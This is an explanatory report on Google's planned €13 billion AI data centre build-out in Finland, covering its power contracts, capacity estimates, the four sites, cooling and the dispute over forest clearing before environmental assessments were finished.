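# Google's €13 billion data centre investment in Finland

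## What Google announced in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028 to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) and its other online services. It plans to expand its one existing Finnish data centre, at Hamina on the south-eastern coast, and to build three more farther north, at Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Google describes this as its largest single investment in Europe. On the same day it disclosed a 22-year contract to buy up to half the capacity of the Loviisa nuclear plant, along with two wind power contracts and a large battery.

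Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, spoke to reporters about the plan in Helsinki. She called the electricity side of it "bring your own power", according to Lehto's Reuters report, *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power*. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo welcomed the investment and said Finland had enough electricity for it.

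### Data centres and the electricity they use

A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, which are computers that store data and do calculations for people elsewhere. When someone in Finland opens a map, plays a YouTube video or asks Google's AI model, Gemini, a question, servers in a data centre like the one at Hamina handle the request. The servers run day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, so the operator also needs a cooling system, which usually needs electricity too.

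AI increases power use because it needs far more arithmetic. A conventional web search relies largely on an index prepared in advance. A language model computes each answer afresh, a word or part of a word at a time, and every step can take billions of multiplications. Training the model beforehand, which sets its internal numbers, can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Each of those chips draws much more power than an ordinary processor, and operators pack them close together. Better chips do more work per unit of electricity, but demand has grown faster than the savings. According to ESG Today's *Google Backs its Biggest-Ever Investment in Europe*, Google has acknowledged that its climate goals are becoming harder to reach because it is building AI infrastructure faster than power grids are moving away from fossil fuels.

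Discussions of the Finnish plan use two easily confused units, megawatts (MW) and terawatt-hours (TWh). Megawatts measure the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a user consumes it, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). A data centre's capacity in megawatts is the most power it can draw at once. Terawatt-hours measure the total energy produced or used over a period. A steady draw of 1 GW for a year comes to 8.76 TWh.

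The difference between capacity and output matters most when comparing power sources. Loviisa's two reactors have a capacity of 507 MW each, and Fortum's *Inside information* (2026), the stock exchange release on the nuclear contract, puts their combined output at about 8 TWh a year. That is roughly 90% of what they would produce at full capacity all year. Alajoki-Peuralinna, one of the wind farms in the announcement, has 14 turbines with a combined capacity of about 90 MW, and its owner expects 0.25 TWh a year, according to Suomen Hyötytuuli's *Alajoki-Peuralinna wind farm*. That is about a third of what the turbines would produce at full capacity, because the wind does not always blow. At the same ratio, the total of 629 MW of Finnish wind power that Google has now contracted would average about 200 MW over a year.

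A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named plant on agreed terms. *Powering our Finnish data center with Swedish wind energy* (Sterin, 2013) describes Google's first PPA for Hamina. In 2013, a developer had planning approval for a 72 MW wind farm in northern Sweden, and Google agreed to buy the farm's entire output for ten years. The turbines feed the shared Nordic grid, and the data centre draws from that grid rather than through a dedicated cable from the farm. The contract sets out who pays whom. It gives the seller a predictable income, which makes the plant easier to finance, and the buyer a predictable price. When Google signed its first wind contracts in Finland, it said that long-term, fixed-price deals reduced its exposure to volatile fuel prices.

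Fortum, a listed Finnish energy company with about 4,500 employees, owns the Loviisa plant outright and is the seller in the nuclear contract. Fingrid runs Finland's high-voltage transmission grid and connects large users to it. Google says it chose its northern sites together with Fingrid, the local municipalities and Business Finland, the government agency that promotes foreign investment.

### Google in Finland before 2026

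Google's first site in Finland was a disused paper mill in Hamina. Google bought it from the forestry company Stora Enso in 2009 and opened the data centre in 2011, according to *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026). The site is on the Gulf of Finland, so Google could cool the servers with seawater.

By May 2019 Google had put €800 million into converting the mill, and it then announced a further data centre at Hamina for about €600 million, according to Reuters' *Google to invest in Finnish data centre* (2019). In May 2024 it announced another €1 billion. It had already invested €3.5 billion in Hamina and related infrastructure since 2009, and the new money would take the total above €4.5 billion, according to Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center* (2024). The two sums from 2019 add up to only €1.4 billion, so Google evidently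 spent much more at Hamina than those figures show.

Finland appeals to data centre companies because it has cold winters, plentiful electricity and a reliable grid. Winter temperatures in the north are often well below minus 10°C, and the cold air can do part of the cooling. The electricity is also mostly low-carbon, which matters to companies with climate targets. Lehto, in a second Reuters report, *Finland risks strained power supply after Google AI deal, opposition warns*, named these attractions for the Nordic region as a whole, so they do not by themselves explain a preference for Finland over Sweden or Norway.

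Finland's other attraction is its available land. The country is about the size of Germany but has fewer than six million people. A modern data centre campus needs a lot of space, and the Vaala site alone covers about 460 hectares.

ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub* reports that the Finnish data centre market has grown by 57% since 2024, according to the property firm Savills. Microsoft signed a preliminary agreement in June 2026 for 190 hectares in Vaasa and Mustasaari, on the west coast, and TikTok is investing €1 billion in a 150 MW data centre in Kouvola, in the south-east.

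### Two descriptions of the €13 billion

Google published several texts on 9 September that differ on what the €13 billion covers. In its press release, Google (2026) announced plans to invest "at least €13 billion in digital infrastructure", then listed clean energy projects and funds for nature and local communities in a sentence that begins "In addition". In the company blog post *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, Koley (2026) spread the same sum over "digital infrastructure, clean energy projects and economic partnerships". Koley, the vice president in charge of Google's global infrastructure, also left out "at least".

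Journalists differed on whether the announced investments included energy spending. Lehto counted grid improvements, clean energy and batteries among them, whereas ITPro described the energy spending as happening alongside them.

The difference between the two readings probably involves little money, at least as far as the power contracts are concerned. Under a PPA, the buyer pays for electricity as it is delivered, and the Loviisa contract starts small in 2028 and reaches half the plant's capacity only in 2030. Neither company has published the price. At an illustrative €50 per megawatt-hour, half of Loviisa's annual output would cost about €200 million a year, and nearly all of that spending would come after the two-year programme has ended. Fortum, which owns the plant, makes the investments in it. On either reading, most of the €13 billion should therefore go to data centres and their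 supporting infrastructure.

The press release is the more formal of the two texts and the better guide, but it does not define the "other supporting infrastructure investments and partnerships" that Google includes in the sum, or give the amount for each of the four sites.

### Contracts, plans and intentions

The announcement included signed contracts, spending plans, and ideas that Google and its partners have only agreed to study. The table lists them separately, starting with the firmest.

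| Item | Size and timing | Standing in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind PPA, Matkussaari farm (Valorem) | Farm of 148.5 MW; ten years | Signed in 2024 |
| Wind PPA, Alajoki-Peuralinna farm (Suomen Hyötytuuli) | Farm of about 90 MW; long-term | Signed in 2024 |
| Nuclear PPA, Loviisa (Fortum) | Up to 50% of capacity; 22 years from 2028 | Signed |
| Battery near the Kajaani site | 94 MW; operating in late 2027 | Under contract |
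| Local education, research and economic projects | €31 million over four years | Pledged |
| Data centres and supporting infrastructure | At least €13 billion in 2027 and 2028 | Planned |
| New reactors at Loviisa, more renewable and flexible capacity | No size or date | Memorandum with Fortum |
| Cutting data centre demand when the grid is short of power | No size or date | Feasibility to be explored |

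Google's announcement made the wind contracts seem newer than they are. A third Google text from the same day, *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026), listed them under "new partnerships". Suomen Hyötytuuli, a wind company owned by eight Finnish city energy companies, dates its contract to 2024, and its farm has been running since April 2025. Google also signed for Matkussaari in 2024, and that farm has been running since May 2025, according to a release from the French-owned developer Valorem, available through energy-pedia's *Finland* (2026). Both sellers say the contracts helped bring new capacity to the grid, which may well have been true when they were signed. But both farms were running more than a year before Google unveiled the €13 billion plan, so the farms are not a new response to the demand the plan will create.

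The nuclear contract is new and binding. Roschier's *Fortum and Google sign 22-year nuclear power PPA* (2026), an account by the law firm that advised Fortum, distinguishes the contract and a separate battery agreement from the memorandum. The contract supports a lifetime extension, the investment and licensing that let a nuclear plant run beyond its original closing date. The sale still depends on this work, which Fortum estimates will cost about €1 billion. In September, €700 million of that was still awaiting investment decisions, which Fortum will take one by one. Fortum says the contract gives it the revenue certainty to continue the whole programme, so a refusal to invest at this stage would be surprising.

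Google has contracted the battery system, and Fortum has agreed to optimise its use, which means choosing when it charges and discharges. The battery can deliver up to 94 MW of power, but Google and Fortum have not said how many megawatt-hours it will store, so it is unclear whether it could run at full power for one hour or several.

The data centres themselves, which account for most of the money, remain a plan. Google said in its press release that it "plans to invest". In September it listed both new projects as "in development" on the web pages *Muhos, Finland* (2026) and *Vaala, Finland* (2026), and said activity there was limited to preliminary infrastructure work.

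On 6 October the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority told Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland to suspend environmentally significant preparatory work at Muhos and Kajaani until the company had completed the environmental impact assessments, the public studies required before a large project can receive permits. Both assessments were due for completion before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026). Rahko (2026) reported on 14 October, in *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*, that Google had accepted the condition and would resume work only once the assessments were finished. A short pause need not disrupt a programme that starts in 2027, but a long one would, because Google has given itself only two years.

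The assessment documents for Vaala provide for four server buildings, the first due in 2029 and the last after 2031 (Salmela and Kallio, 2026, *Google varautuu laajentamaan Vaalan datakeskuksen nelinkertaiseksi nopeasti*). The spending in 2027 and 2028 would therefore pay for construction at Vaala, but not for a working data centre. If Google builds the other three buildings, they will cost several billion euros more.

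The memorandum of understanding with Fortum is the least binding part of the package, since such documents do not normally oblige either side to build or buy anything. The two companies will look for business models that could make new reactors at Loviisa competitive, explore further renewable and flexible capacity, and examine whether Fortum sites with power connections would suit future Google data centres. Fortum has concluded that new nuclear power needs contracted customers, co-investors, a way of sharing risk and very good project execution. Google could plausibly become a customer, and perhaps a co-investor, but it has agreed to neither.

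Frances and Vens wrote that Google would also explore the feasibility of demand response with grid operators. Demand response means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of power. Google piloted it at Hamina during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, so it is much closer to practical use than the reactors are.

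## What the €13 billion buys

A data centre budget first covers land, site preparation and an electricity grid connection. It then pays for the halls, which are fairly plain industrial buildings, and their power and cooling equipment. Transformers step the grid's high voltage down to a level the servers can use. Batteries and backup generators take over if the grid fails, and pumps, heat exchangers and fans carry the heat away. The servers and the network equipment that links them come last.

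Land is a small part of the cost. Even at an illustrative €50,000 a hectare, many times the usual price of Finnish forest, the 460 hectares at Vaala would cost €23 million, less than 0.2% of the programme.

Servers are the largest item. Alphabet plans to spend about 60% of its worldwide capital budget for 2026 on servers and 40% on data centres and network equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). In earlier data centre projects, hardware, mainly servers, made up 55–70% of the cost, according to the Industrial Union, a Finnish trade union, cited in Kaleva's *Googlen Suomi-sijoituksissa on aimo annos optimismia* (2026).

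How long the investment lasts depends partly on how much of it goes to servers. A building and its transformers can work for decades, but data centre companies typically replace servers after five or six years. If Google spends 60% of the €13 billion on servers, it will have to replace about €7.8 billion of equipment by the mid-2030s, long before the Loviisa contract ends around 2050.

### Whether the sum includes servers

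Google has not said whether the €13 billion includes servers. The press release from Google mentions neither servers nor chips.

The €13 billion probably includes the equipment inside the data centres. In remarks Alphabet has published, its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, used the term "technical infrastructure" for the company's chips, data centres and network equipment together. Finnish experts have read the announcement the same way. Janne Huovari of the Finance Ministry told the news agency STT that most of the investment's value was equipment that Finland does not make. Matti Roitto, a researcher at the Industrial Union, said that Google was not really investing €13 billion in Finland, but carrying out a project there with that calculated value. These comments fit the usual costs of such projects, but they are not confirmation from Google.

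The timetable is a reason to expect servers to make up a smaller share of the spending than usual. Companies install servers when a building is nearly finished, and the first building at Vaala is not due until 2029, so Google may buy most of Vaala's servers after the two-year programme has ended. It could install new servers much sooner at Hamina, where it already operates a site.

### An estimate of the capacity

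Google has not published a total capacity for the programme. The only such figure in its announcement texts is a hypothetical 1 GW of new demand, which Frances and Vens used to describe a study of where to put data centres and labelled illustrative in a footnote.

The capacity Google could build can be roughly estimated from costs. The closest comparison is TikTok's 150 MW data centre in Kouvola, whose €1 billion budget comes to about €6.7 million per megawatt. It is unclear whether that budget includes servers, but this estimate assumes it does not, because a megawatt of AI servers alone can easily cost more than €6.7 million. Google's capacity in megawatts would then be the money left after buying servers, divided by €6.7 million.

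| Share of the €13 billion spent on servers | Left for everything else | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | €13 billion | 1,950 MW |
| 55% (low end of the Industrial Union's range) | €5.9 billion | 880 MW |
| 60% (Alphabet's worldwide share) | €5.2 billion | 780 MW |
| 70% (high end of the Industrial Union's range) | €3.9 billion | 590 MW |

These estimates rest on a single project's announced budget, and the true figures could differ a lot. AI servers sit closer together and need more cooling than ordinary ones, so Google may pay more per megawatt than TikTok. At €10 million per megawatt, the estimate would fall to 1,300 MW if none of the money went on servers, and to 520 MW if 60% did. Some of the spending will go on buildings that open after 2028, and on the "partnerships" that Google includes in the total.

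The estimate would be higher if TikTok's €1 billion includes servers. At the same price per megawatt, Google could build about 1,950 MW with servers included. Google would probably pay more, though, because running large AI models takes more expensive machines than storing and sending out videos.

About 500–900 MW looks more likely than 2 GW. Google's power contracts average about 660 MW over a year, with about 460 MW from half of Loviisa's output and roughly 200 MW from wind farms. This is only weak evidence for the estimate, because Hamina already uses some electricity and Google does not have to match all its demand with such contracts.

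The assumption chosen greatly affects forecasts of Finnish electricity demand. Running at full capacity all year, 780 MW of data centres would use 6.8 TWh, somewhat less than Loviisa produces. At 1,950 MW they would use 17 TWh, more than twice Loviisa's output.

### The sum next to Alphabet's other spending

The €13 billion was worth $15.1 billion at the exchange rate Lehto uses in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure*. S&P Global reported that Alphabet had raised its 2026 capital spending plan in July from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Spread evenly over two years, the Finnish programme comes to about $7.6 billion a year, or just under 4% of Alphabet's planned worldwide capital spending for 2026.

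Alphabet's spending also more than doubled in a year, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). At the latest rate, Alphabet spends as much as the whole Finnish programme about every 27 days.

Finland's share of the total will probably be smaller still in 2027. Ashkenazi reaffirmed in July that Alphabet planned another significant increase that year, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the 2027 total at $300 billion but gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, Finland would receive about 2.5% of the total.

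The programme looks large compared with Google's other recent European investments. In autumn 2025 Google announced £5 billion for the UK over two years, €5 billion for Belgium over two years, and €5.5 billion for Germany between 2026 and 2029. Finland's €6.5 billion a year is more than twice the annual rate of any of these. The British sum also covers research and engineering, so the gap in data centre spending is probably wider.

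In 2019 Google promised €3 billion for data centres across Europe over two years. That brought its total investment in European digital infrastructure since 2007 to €15 billion, according to ITPro's *Google invests $3 billion in European data centre expansion*. Google now plans to spend nearly that total, €13 billion, in Finland alone in two years. Part of the increase reflects inflation and the high price of AI chips, so capacity will grow less than spending.

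### Other companies' projects in Finland

In southern Finland, Microsoft is developing its first Finnish data centre region, a group of sites that provides cloud services from within the country. According to *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026), it started the project with Fortum, whose 2022 announcement included a plan to use the waste heat for district heating.

Microsoft's plans on the west coast are at a much earlier stage. In September it was still applying to build on its land in Vaasa and Mustasaari. Teemu Vidgrén, who runs Microsoft Finland, said the next step was to explore what the company could develop on the site. Microsoft has not given a cost for the project.

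ITPro dates TikTok's €1 billion Kouvola plan to 2025, while Hong dates it to April 2026 and calls Kouvola the company's second Finnish facility. They may be describing different projects, in which case TikTok is spending more in Finland than either account shows.

According to Hong's headline, Google is joining Microsoft and TikTok "in betting over $30.2 billion on Finland". The article does not itemise the total, but three of its figures add up to exactly $30.2 billion: $15.1 billion from Google, $1.1 billion for Kouvola, and $14 billion for Project Clover, TikTok's ten-year programme to protect user data across Europe. If Hong added these figures, nearly half the total is not specifically for Finland, Kouvola is probably counted twice because it is part of Project Clover, and nothing is included for Microsoft.

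Without Project Clover, the total falls to about $16.2 billion, and Google accounts for 93% of it. This lower total understates the Finnish market because Microsoft's southern sites are clearly worth a lot, but $30.2 billion is not a usable figure for investment in Finland.

### How binding the pledge is

Google has not published any binding commitment to the Finnish state or the four municipalities to spend the €13 billion, and it has not announced any penalty for spending less.

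Alphabet has made firmer commitments than the Finnish programme. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly filing for September lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. The purchase commitments are contracts for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so Alphabet cannot simply drop them if its priorities change. The Finnish programme will become binding in the same way, one contract at a time, as Google hires builders and orders transformers.

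Servers are the easiest part of the programme to move. If construction in Finland falls behind, Google can send the chips it has ordered to any other data centre with enough space and power. A long delay could therefore sharply cut actual spending in Finland in 2027 and 2028 without Google cancelling a site, if servers make up more than half of the €13 billion. The pause in work at Muhos and Kajaani makes some delay possible.

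Google is still likely to build most of what it has announced. It has spent far more at Hamina than its early announcements suggested, and the Loviisa contract commits it to buying Finnish electricity for 22 years. Google could presumably resell power it did not need, but it would have little reason to sign such a long contract unless it expected to use most of the electricity itself.

Outsiders will struggle to check whether Google has spent the €13 billion it promised, because Alphabet reports capital spending for the whole group and does not publish a figure for Finland.

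### After the fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October, and its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, according to Gerut. Miller (2026) reported in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* that the company had lost nearly $500 billion in market value by the end of the next day. Search revenue had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and investors were also worried about the cost of AI.

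Alphabet's capital spending has outgrown the cash its businesses bring in. In the third quarter it came to 121% of operating cash flow, which left free cash flow, the money remaining after capital spending, at minus $9.1 billion. Rijo reports that Alphabet covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of new notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had also announced raising $84.8 billion in equity.

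Alphabet has not announced a spending cut in response to any of this, and Google has not announced any change to the Finnish programme. Alphabet confirmed its 2026 forecast with its results, which means spending another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its shares came under pressure again on 2 December, this time over new AI investment plans, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026).

That could change if investors become less willing to fund the spending. Alphabet would then probably consider cutting projects with few signed contracts first, which in Finland means the new northern sites rather than Hamina. But even cancelling the whole Finnish programme would save about $7.6 billion a year, less than Alphabet's cash shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

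## The four sites: land, buildings, cooling and permits

Hamina, Google's only working data centre in Finland, is the best example of how a finished site works. The other three sites were mostly commercial forest when Google arrived. They are too far inland for seawater cooling, and as of December 2026 Google had not completed an environmental impact assessment (EIA) for any of them.

### Cooling and heat reuse at Hamina

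The old paper mill drew water from the Gulf of Finland through a tunnel in the bedrock, and Google reused the tunnel when it converted the buildings. Fans push cool air through the servers, and the warmed air then passes over coils carrying fresh water, which absorbs the heat. In the densest AI machines, air cannot carry heat away fast enough, so operators usually run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips.

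The warmed fresh water then flows to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates with fresh water on one side of each plate and seawater on the other. Heat passes through the metal but the two kinds of water never mix, which keeps salt away from the equipment. The fresh water returns to the halls to collect more heat. Google mixes the warmed seawater with cold seawater before releasing it, to bring it closer to the gulf's temperature. The sea is cold for most of the year, so the system needs little electricity beyond what its pumps use.

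Some of the heat can go to the town instead. Hamina has a district heating network, a loop of insulated pipes that carries hot water from a central plant to homes, schools and offices. Water from a server hall is usually too cool for such a network, which may need 70°C or more in winter. A heat pump raises the temperature, using electricity to move heat from cooler water to hotter water. In 2024 Google agreed to supply the heat free of charge to the local energy company, Haminan Energia. The two companies designed the scheme to cover 80% of the network's annual need.

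That figure is for the whole year and will vary from day to day. Servers give off about as much heat in July as in January, but demand for heating peaks in cold spells. Haminan Energia will therefore probably still need boilers in the coldest weeks, and Google will still need to release surplus heat into the sea in summer.

### The land

The planning papers for the new sites are in the name of Google's subsidiary, Tuike Finland. *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi* (Vuorela, 2023), the EIA programme for an earlier Hamina project, lists a google.com email address for Tuike's contact person. Tuike gave the same Hamina street address in its papers for Muhos and Kajaani as in that programme, so there is no real doubt that these are Google's projects.

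Metsähallitus, the state forest agency, sold Google about 1,400 hectares in Kajaani and Muhos for €27 million, or about €19,000 a hectare. Google also bought about 900 hectares in Vaala. The project areas in the planning papers are smaller than the purchases, which explains why published figures for the same site can differ. The Kajaani and Muhos project areas total 976 hectares, about 70% of the land Google bought there, and the Vaala project area is about half the purchase. The rest could serve as a buffer or room for later expansion.

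| Site | Project area | Server buildings in the EIA programme | Fuel power of backup generators | EIA programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kajaani (Otanmäki) | 405 ha | 8 | Above 300 MW | June 2025 |
| Muhos | 571 ha | 9 | Above 300 MW | September 2025 |
| Vaala | About 460 ha | Up to 4 | Up to 1,500 MW | Published by 1 October 2026 |

The Kajaani site is about 30 km from the city, beside the former mining village of Otanmäki, whose nearest houses are about 150 metres from the boundary. It includes an old iron and vanadium mine, and two places where the soil still needs checking for contamination. Most of the land is commercial forest and drained bog, according to Tuike Finland's environmental impact assessment programme for the site, *Palvelinkeskus, Kajaani-Otanmäki* (2025). Surveyors found no habitats protected by the Nature Conservation Act, but they marked out 12 smaller areas of natural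 value, mostly near-natural wooded mires. The project will need a separate assessment of its effects on two nearby areas in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected sites.

The Muhos site is about 4 km north-east of the town centre, between the Oulujoki river and a railway. The Vaala site is about 5 km north-west of the municipal centre. Both are close to large substations on the national grid.

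### Why backup generators trigger an assessment

Finnish law requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA) for these projects because of their backup generators, which have to be powerful enough to replace the grid. The threshold is 300 MW of combined fuel power, the rate at which the generators can use the energy in their fuel. A diesel generator turns about 40% of that energy into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 120 MW of electrical output. The backup generators for one large server building may be enough to reach it.

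The developer first files an EIA programme, a plan of what it will study. The public and other authorities comment, and the responsible authority issues an opinion on what the plan lacks. The developer then carries out the studies and files an EIA report. After another round of comments, the authority ends the procedure with a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects.

Authorities use the EIA as evidence when they decide on permits, but it is not itself a permit. Google needs a local plan that allows a data centre on the site, and building permits. Generators above 50 MW of fuel power need an environmental permit, large fuel stores need approval from the safety agency Tukes, and taking water from a river or lake may need a water permit.

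### What the papers imply about power

Generator capacity gives a rough idea of how much electricity a site could use. Salmela (2026) reported generators with up to 1,500 MW of fuel power for the Vaala site in *Vaalan datakeskuksesta on saatavilla uutta tietoa*. At 40% efficiency, they could produce 600 MW of electricity, or 150 MW for each of the four buildings. The buildings would probably draw somewhat less, because operators install spare generators.

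The North Ostrobothnia district of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation (SLL) estimated electricity demand at Muhos at 1–1.3 GW, based on details in Tuike's EIA programme. The estimate appears in Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the regional environment authority's opinion on the programme. This is about 110–145 MW for each of nine buildings, close to the figure for Vaala.

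The expected water use at Muhos supports the same conclusion. If Google chooses water cooling, the site would take about 20 million cubic metres a year from the Oulujoki. Evaporating a cubic metre of water removes roughly 0.68 MWh of heat. If three quarters of the water evaporated and the rest returned to the river, evaporation would remove about 10 TWh of heat a year, equal to a steady electricity draw of about 1.2 GW. This is only a rough check, because the share that evaporates is an assumption and the water figure may be an upper limit.

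If each of the 21 buildings in the EIA programmes draws 110–150 MW, the three sites would need about 2.3–3.2 GW in total. That is two to three times the capacity of the whole Loviisa plant, and far more than the €13 billion is likely to pay for. The programmes describe the most Google might eventually build. As of November 2025, Google had not made a final investment decision on Muhos.

Google is starting with a much smaller project. Tuike's current project at Muhos has two server buildings, according to Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026), a story from the news agency STT. These may be the first two of the nine, or Google may have cut the plan. The two buildings and the first one at Vaala would together draw about 330–450 MW. Kajaani and the Hamina expansion would add to that, so the total is consistent with the 500–900 MW estimated from the budget.

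Outsiders have had to estimate Google's power needs because the company kept them secret. Halkka (2026) used a freedom of information request for *LVV vaati Googlea paljastamaan datakeskustensa sähköntehon* and found that Google had become more open after the Licensing and Supervision Authority (LVV) pressed it to disclose the figures. LVV now wants the same figures from every data centre operator in Finland. Google's own figures should replace the outside estimates.

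### Cooling without the sea

Tuike is considering the same two cooling systems for Muhos and Kajaani. One uses cooling towers, in which warm water trickles down through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water flows back to the server halls. The system needs a constant supply of new water to replace what evaporates. This would come from the river Oulujoki at Muhos and from the large lake Oulujärvi at Kajaani.

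The other system cools with outside air and uses refrigeration machines on warm days. It needs little water, but it uses more electricity in summer, and its fans can be noisy. Northern Finland has few hot days, so it suits air cooling better than most places where Google builds.

Fortum, which sells Google nuclear power and owns hydropower plants on the Oulujoki river, objected to the use of river water for cooling. It told the North Ostrobothnia ELY Centre that air cooling alone would be best for the environment. It said that taking water from the river would affect all seven power plants on the main channel and could lower the water level of lake Oulujärvi in dry summers. It wanted Tuike to study these effects together with those of other planned data centres.

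Averaged over a year, the amounts of water are small. Twenty million cubic metres a year is about 0.6 cubic metres a second, or roughly 0.25% of the river's average flow. Spread over Oulujärvi, which covers about 900 square kilometres, the water would form a layer about 2 cm deep. If it could all fall 100 metres through turbines, it would generate about 5 GWh a year, far less than the data centre would consume.

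Fortum's point about dry summers is stronger. Cooling towers use the most water in hot weather, when the river may be low, and Kajaani would be taking water from the same system. Warm water flowing back into the river could also weaken the winter ice. Fortum gave the example of a fish farm at Montta, which raises salmon and trout to restock the river and already struggles with warmer water. The fisheries authority did not consider the amount of water large, but it said the assessment would be inadequate without new fish studies, which Tuike had not planned.

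Neighbours were more worried about where the pipes would go. One wrote that the intake would spoil an untouched stretch of river, make the ice dangerous and cut through an old mating ground of the capercaillie, a large forest grouse. Another counted two permanent homes and six holiday homes within 150–200 metres of the planned pumping station. Tuike had not treated that bank as the closest sensitive location. Both neighbours suggested moving the intake to where power lines already cross the river. A third objected to light from the site at night.

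The authority found that the programme broadly met the legal requirements, but it wanted much more detail. It told Tuike to give the size and height of the buildings, describe the generators and fuel storage, map the power line routes, and justify the intake's position or consider other positions. It also told Tuike to assess the greatest impact construction could have, since Google might put up several buildings at once.

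Heat reuse is much less promising at Muhos than at Hamina. EU rules require large data centres to make waste heat available for district heating where technically feasible, but SLL's district branch pointed out that local demand would be far below the supply. Even if each of the municipality's 8,800 residents used 10 MWh of heat a year, they would need less than 0.1 TWh, about 1% of what a 1 GW data centre gives off. Using much more would require a pipeline to the city of Oulu, and SLL knew of no plan to connect the project to other municipalities.

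### The forest clearing

In April 2026 Tuike asked LVV for a ruling on whether its Muhos project needed an assessment, hoping to obtain permits without waiting for one. According to Demokraatti, LVV replied in May that the normal procedure applied, partly because of the size of the area to be felled. The newspaper Helsingin Sanomat found from satellite data that felling nevertheless continued until August, as cited in Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Googlen datakeskushankkeen hakkuille Muhoksella ei herunut poikkeuslupaa* (2026).

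By October contractors had cleared about 330 hectares at Muhos, well over half the project area, and removed the topsoil. The edge of the clearing is about 400 metres from the Oulujoki. *Google Finland cleared about 250,000 trees for a planned data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its tree count from a report in the Guardian. Mari Annala, an ecologist with SLL, said another 150,000 were lost at Kajaani. All Things Nordic's *Google’s Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026) gives more than 530 hectares for the two sites together, which leaves about 200 hectares for Kajaani. Both tree counts then come to about 750 trees per hectare, a plausible density for commercial forest, though Annala may have derived one count from the other.

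Google first defended the felling, telling the news agency AFP that it complied with the Forest Act and that the company's surveys had ensured the protection of the most valuable habitats. But Halkka (2026), in *Ympäristö nyt*, used the satellite images to show that loggers had at first spared areas important for biodiversity, then felled them in July against the nature survey's recommendation.

On 25 September Tuike told LVV that the work had not needed a permit, citing a clause in Finnish building law. Less than three weeks later Antti Järvinen, who runs Google in Finland, apologised in an interview with the broadcaster Yle and said Google had acted on its best understanding of the law at the time. That explanation is hard to accept for the felling after May, when LVV had already given Tuike its view in writing. Google may have believed that it could fell trees as ordinary forestry, separate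 from the data centre project, but LVV had mentioned the felling specifically.

Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV, 2026) explained in its release of 6 October that an assessment is supposed to influence a project before the main decisions are made, because a developer that has already cleared the trees, dug ditches and built roads has fewer alternatives to compare and fewer ways to prevent damage.

A belt of black schist, a sulphur-rich rock, runs through the Muhos site. When digging exposes this rock to air and water, it can produce acid and release metals into streams. The local environmental office said in 2025 that geological studies of the belt were essential, and the Geological Survey of Finland advised mapping it before any digging or quarrying. Tuike's contractors stripped the soil before the assessment was complete, so run-off is now the most urgent environmental question at the site.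 Rahko (2026) reported in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* that the company received more time in November to deliver a report on how it would manage the water there.

Google had faced a similar complaint before. In *Google raivasi suojelualuetta jo vuonna 2020* (Lilja, 2026), Annala recalled that the company cleared protected land at Hamina in 2020 and blamed unclear zoning maps. Annala worries that companies can bypass environmental studies without penalty.

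Koskela (2026), in *Ympäristöjuristi*, reported an environmental lawyer's view that the municipality of Muhos had given in to pressure from Google and might have broken the law itself. No court has ruled on whether it did.

### How long the pause could last

LVV's letter was a formal request to stop work and was not yet enforceable. It covered tree felling, soil removal, digging, quarrying, ditches and site roads, but allowed planning, measurements and soil surveys to continue. If Tuike had refused, LVV would have considered compulsory measures, with the threat of a fine. Google said it stopped work when the letters arrived.

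Completing the assessments will take longer than some reports suggested. LVV expected Tuike's EIA reports during 2026, but each report must then go through public comments and the authority's review. At Muhos, these steps took ten weeks for the much shorter EIA programme, so a report filed at the end of December would be unlikely to complete them before mid-March. Kallio (2026) wrote in *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* that finishing the procedure could easily take half a year, which would mean April 2027.

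A restart in spring would delay Google's two-year programme by a few months. Google could make up some of that time because it has already cleared much of the land it needs. The delay could be longer if LVV finds the studies incomplete or opponents appeal against the permits that follow.

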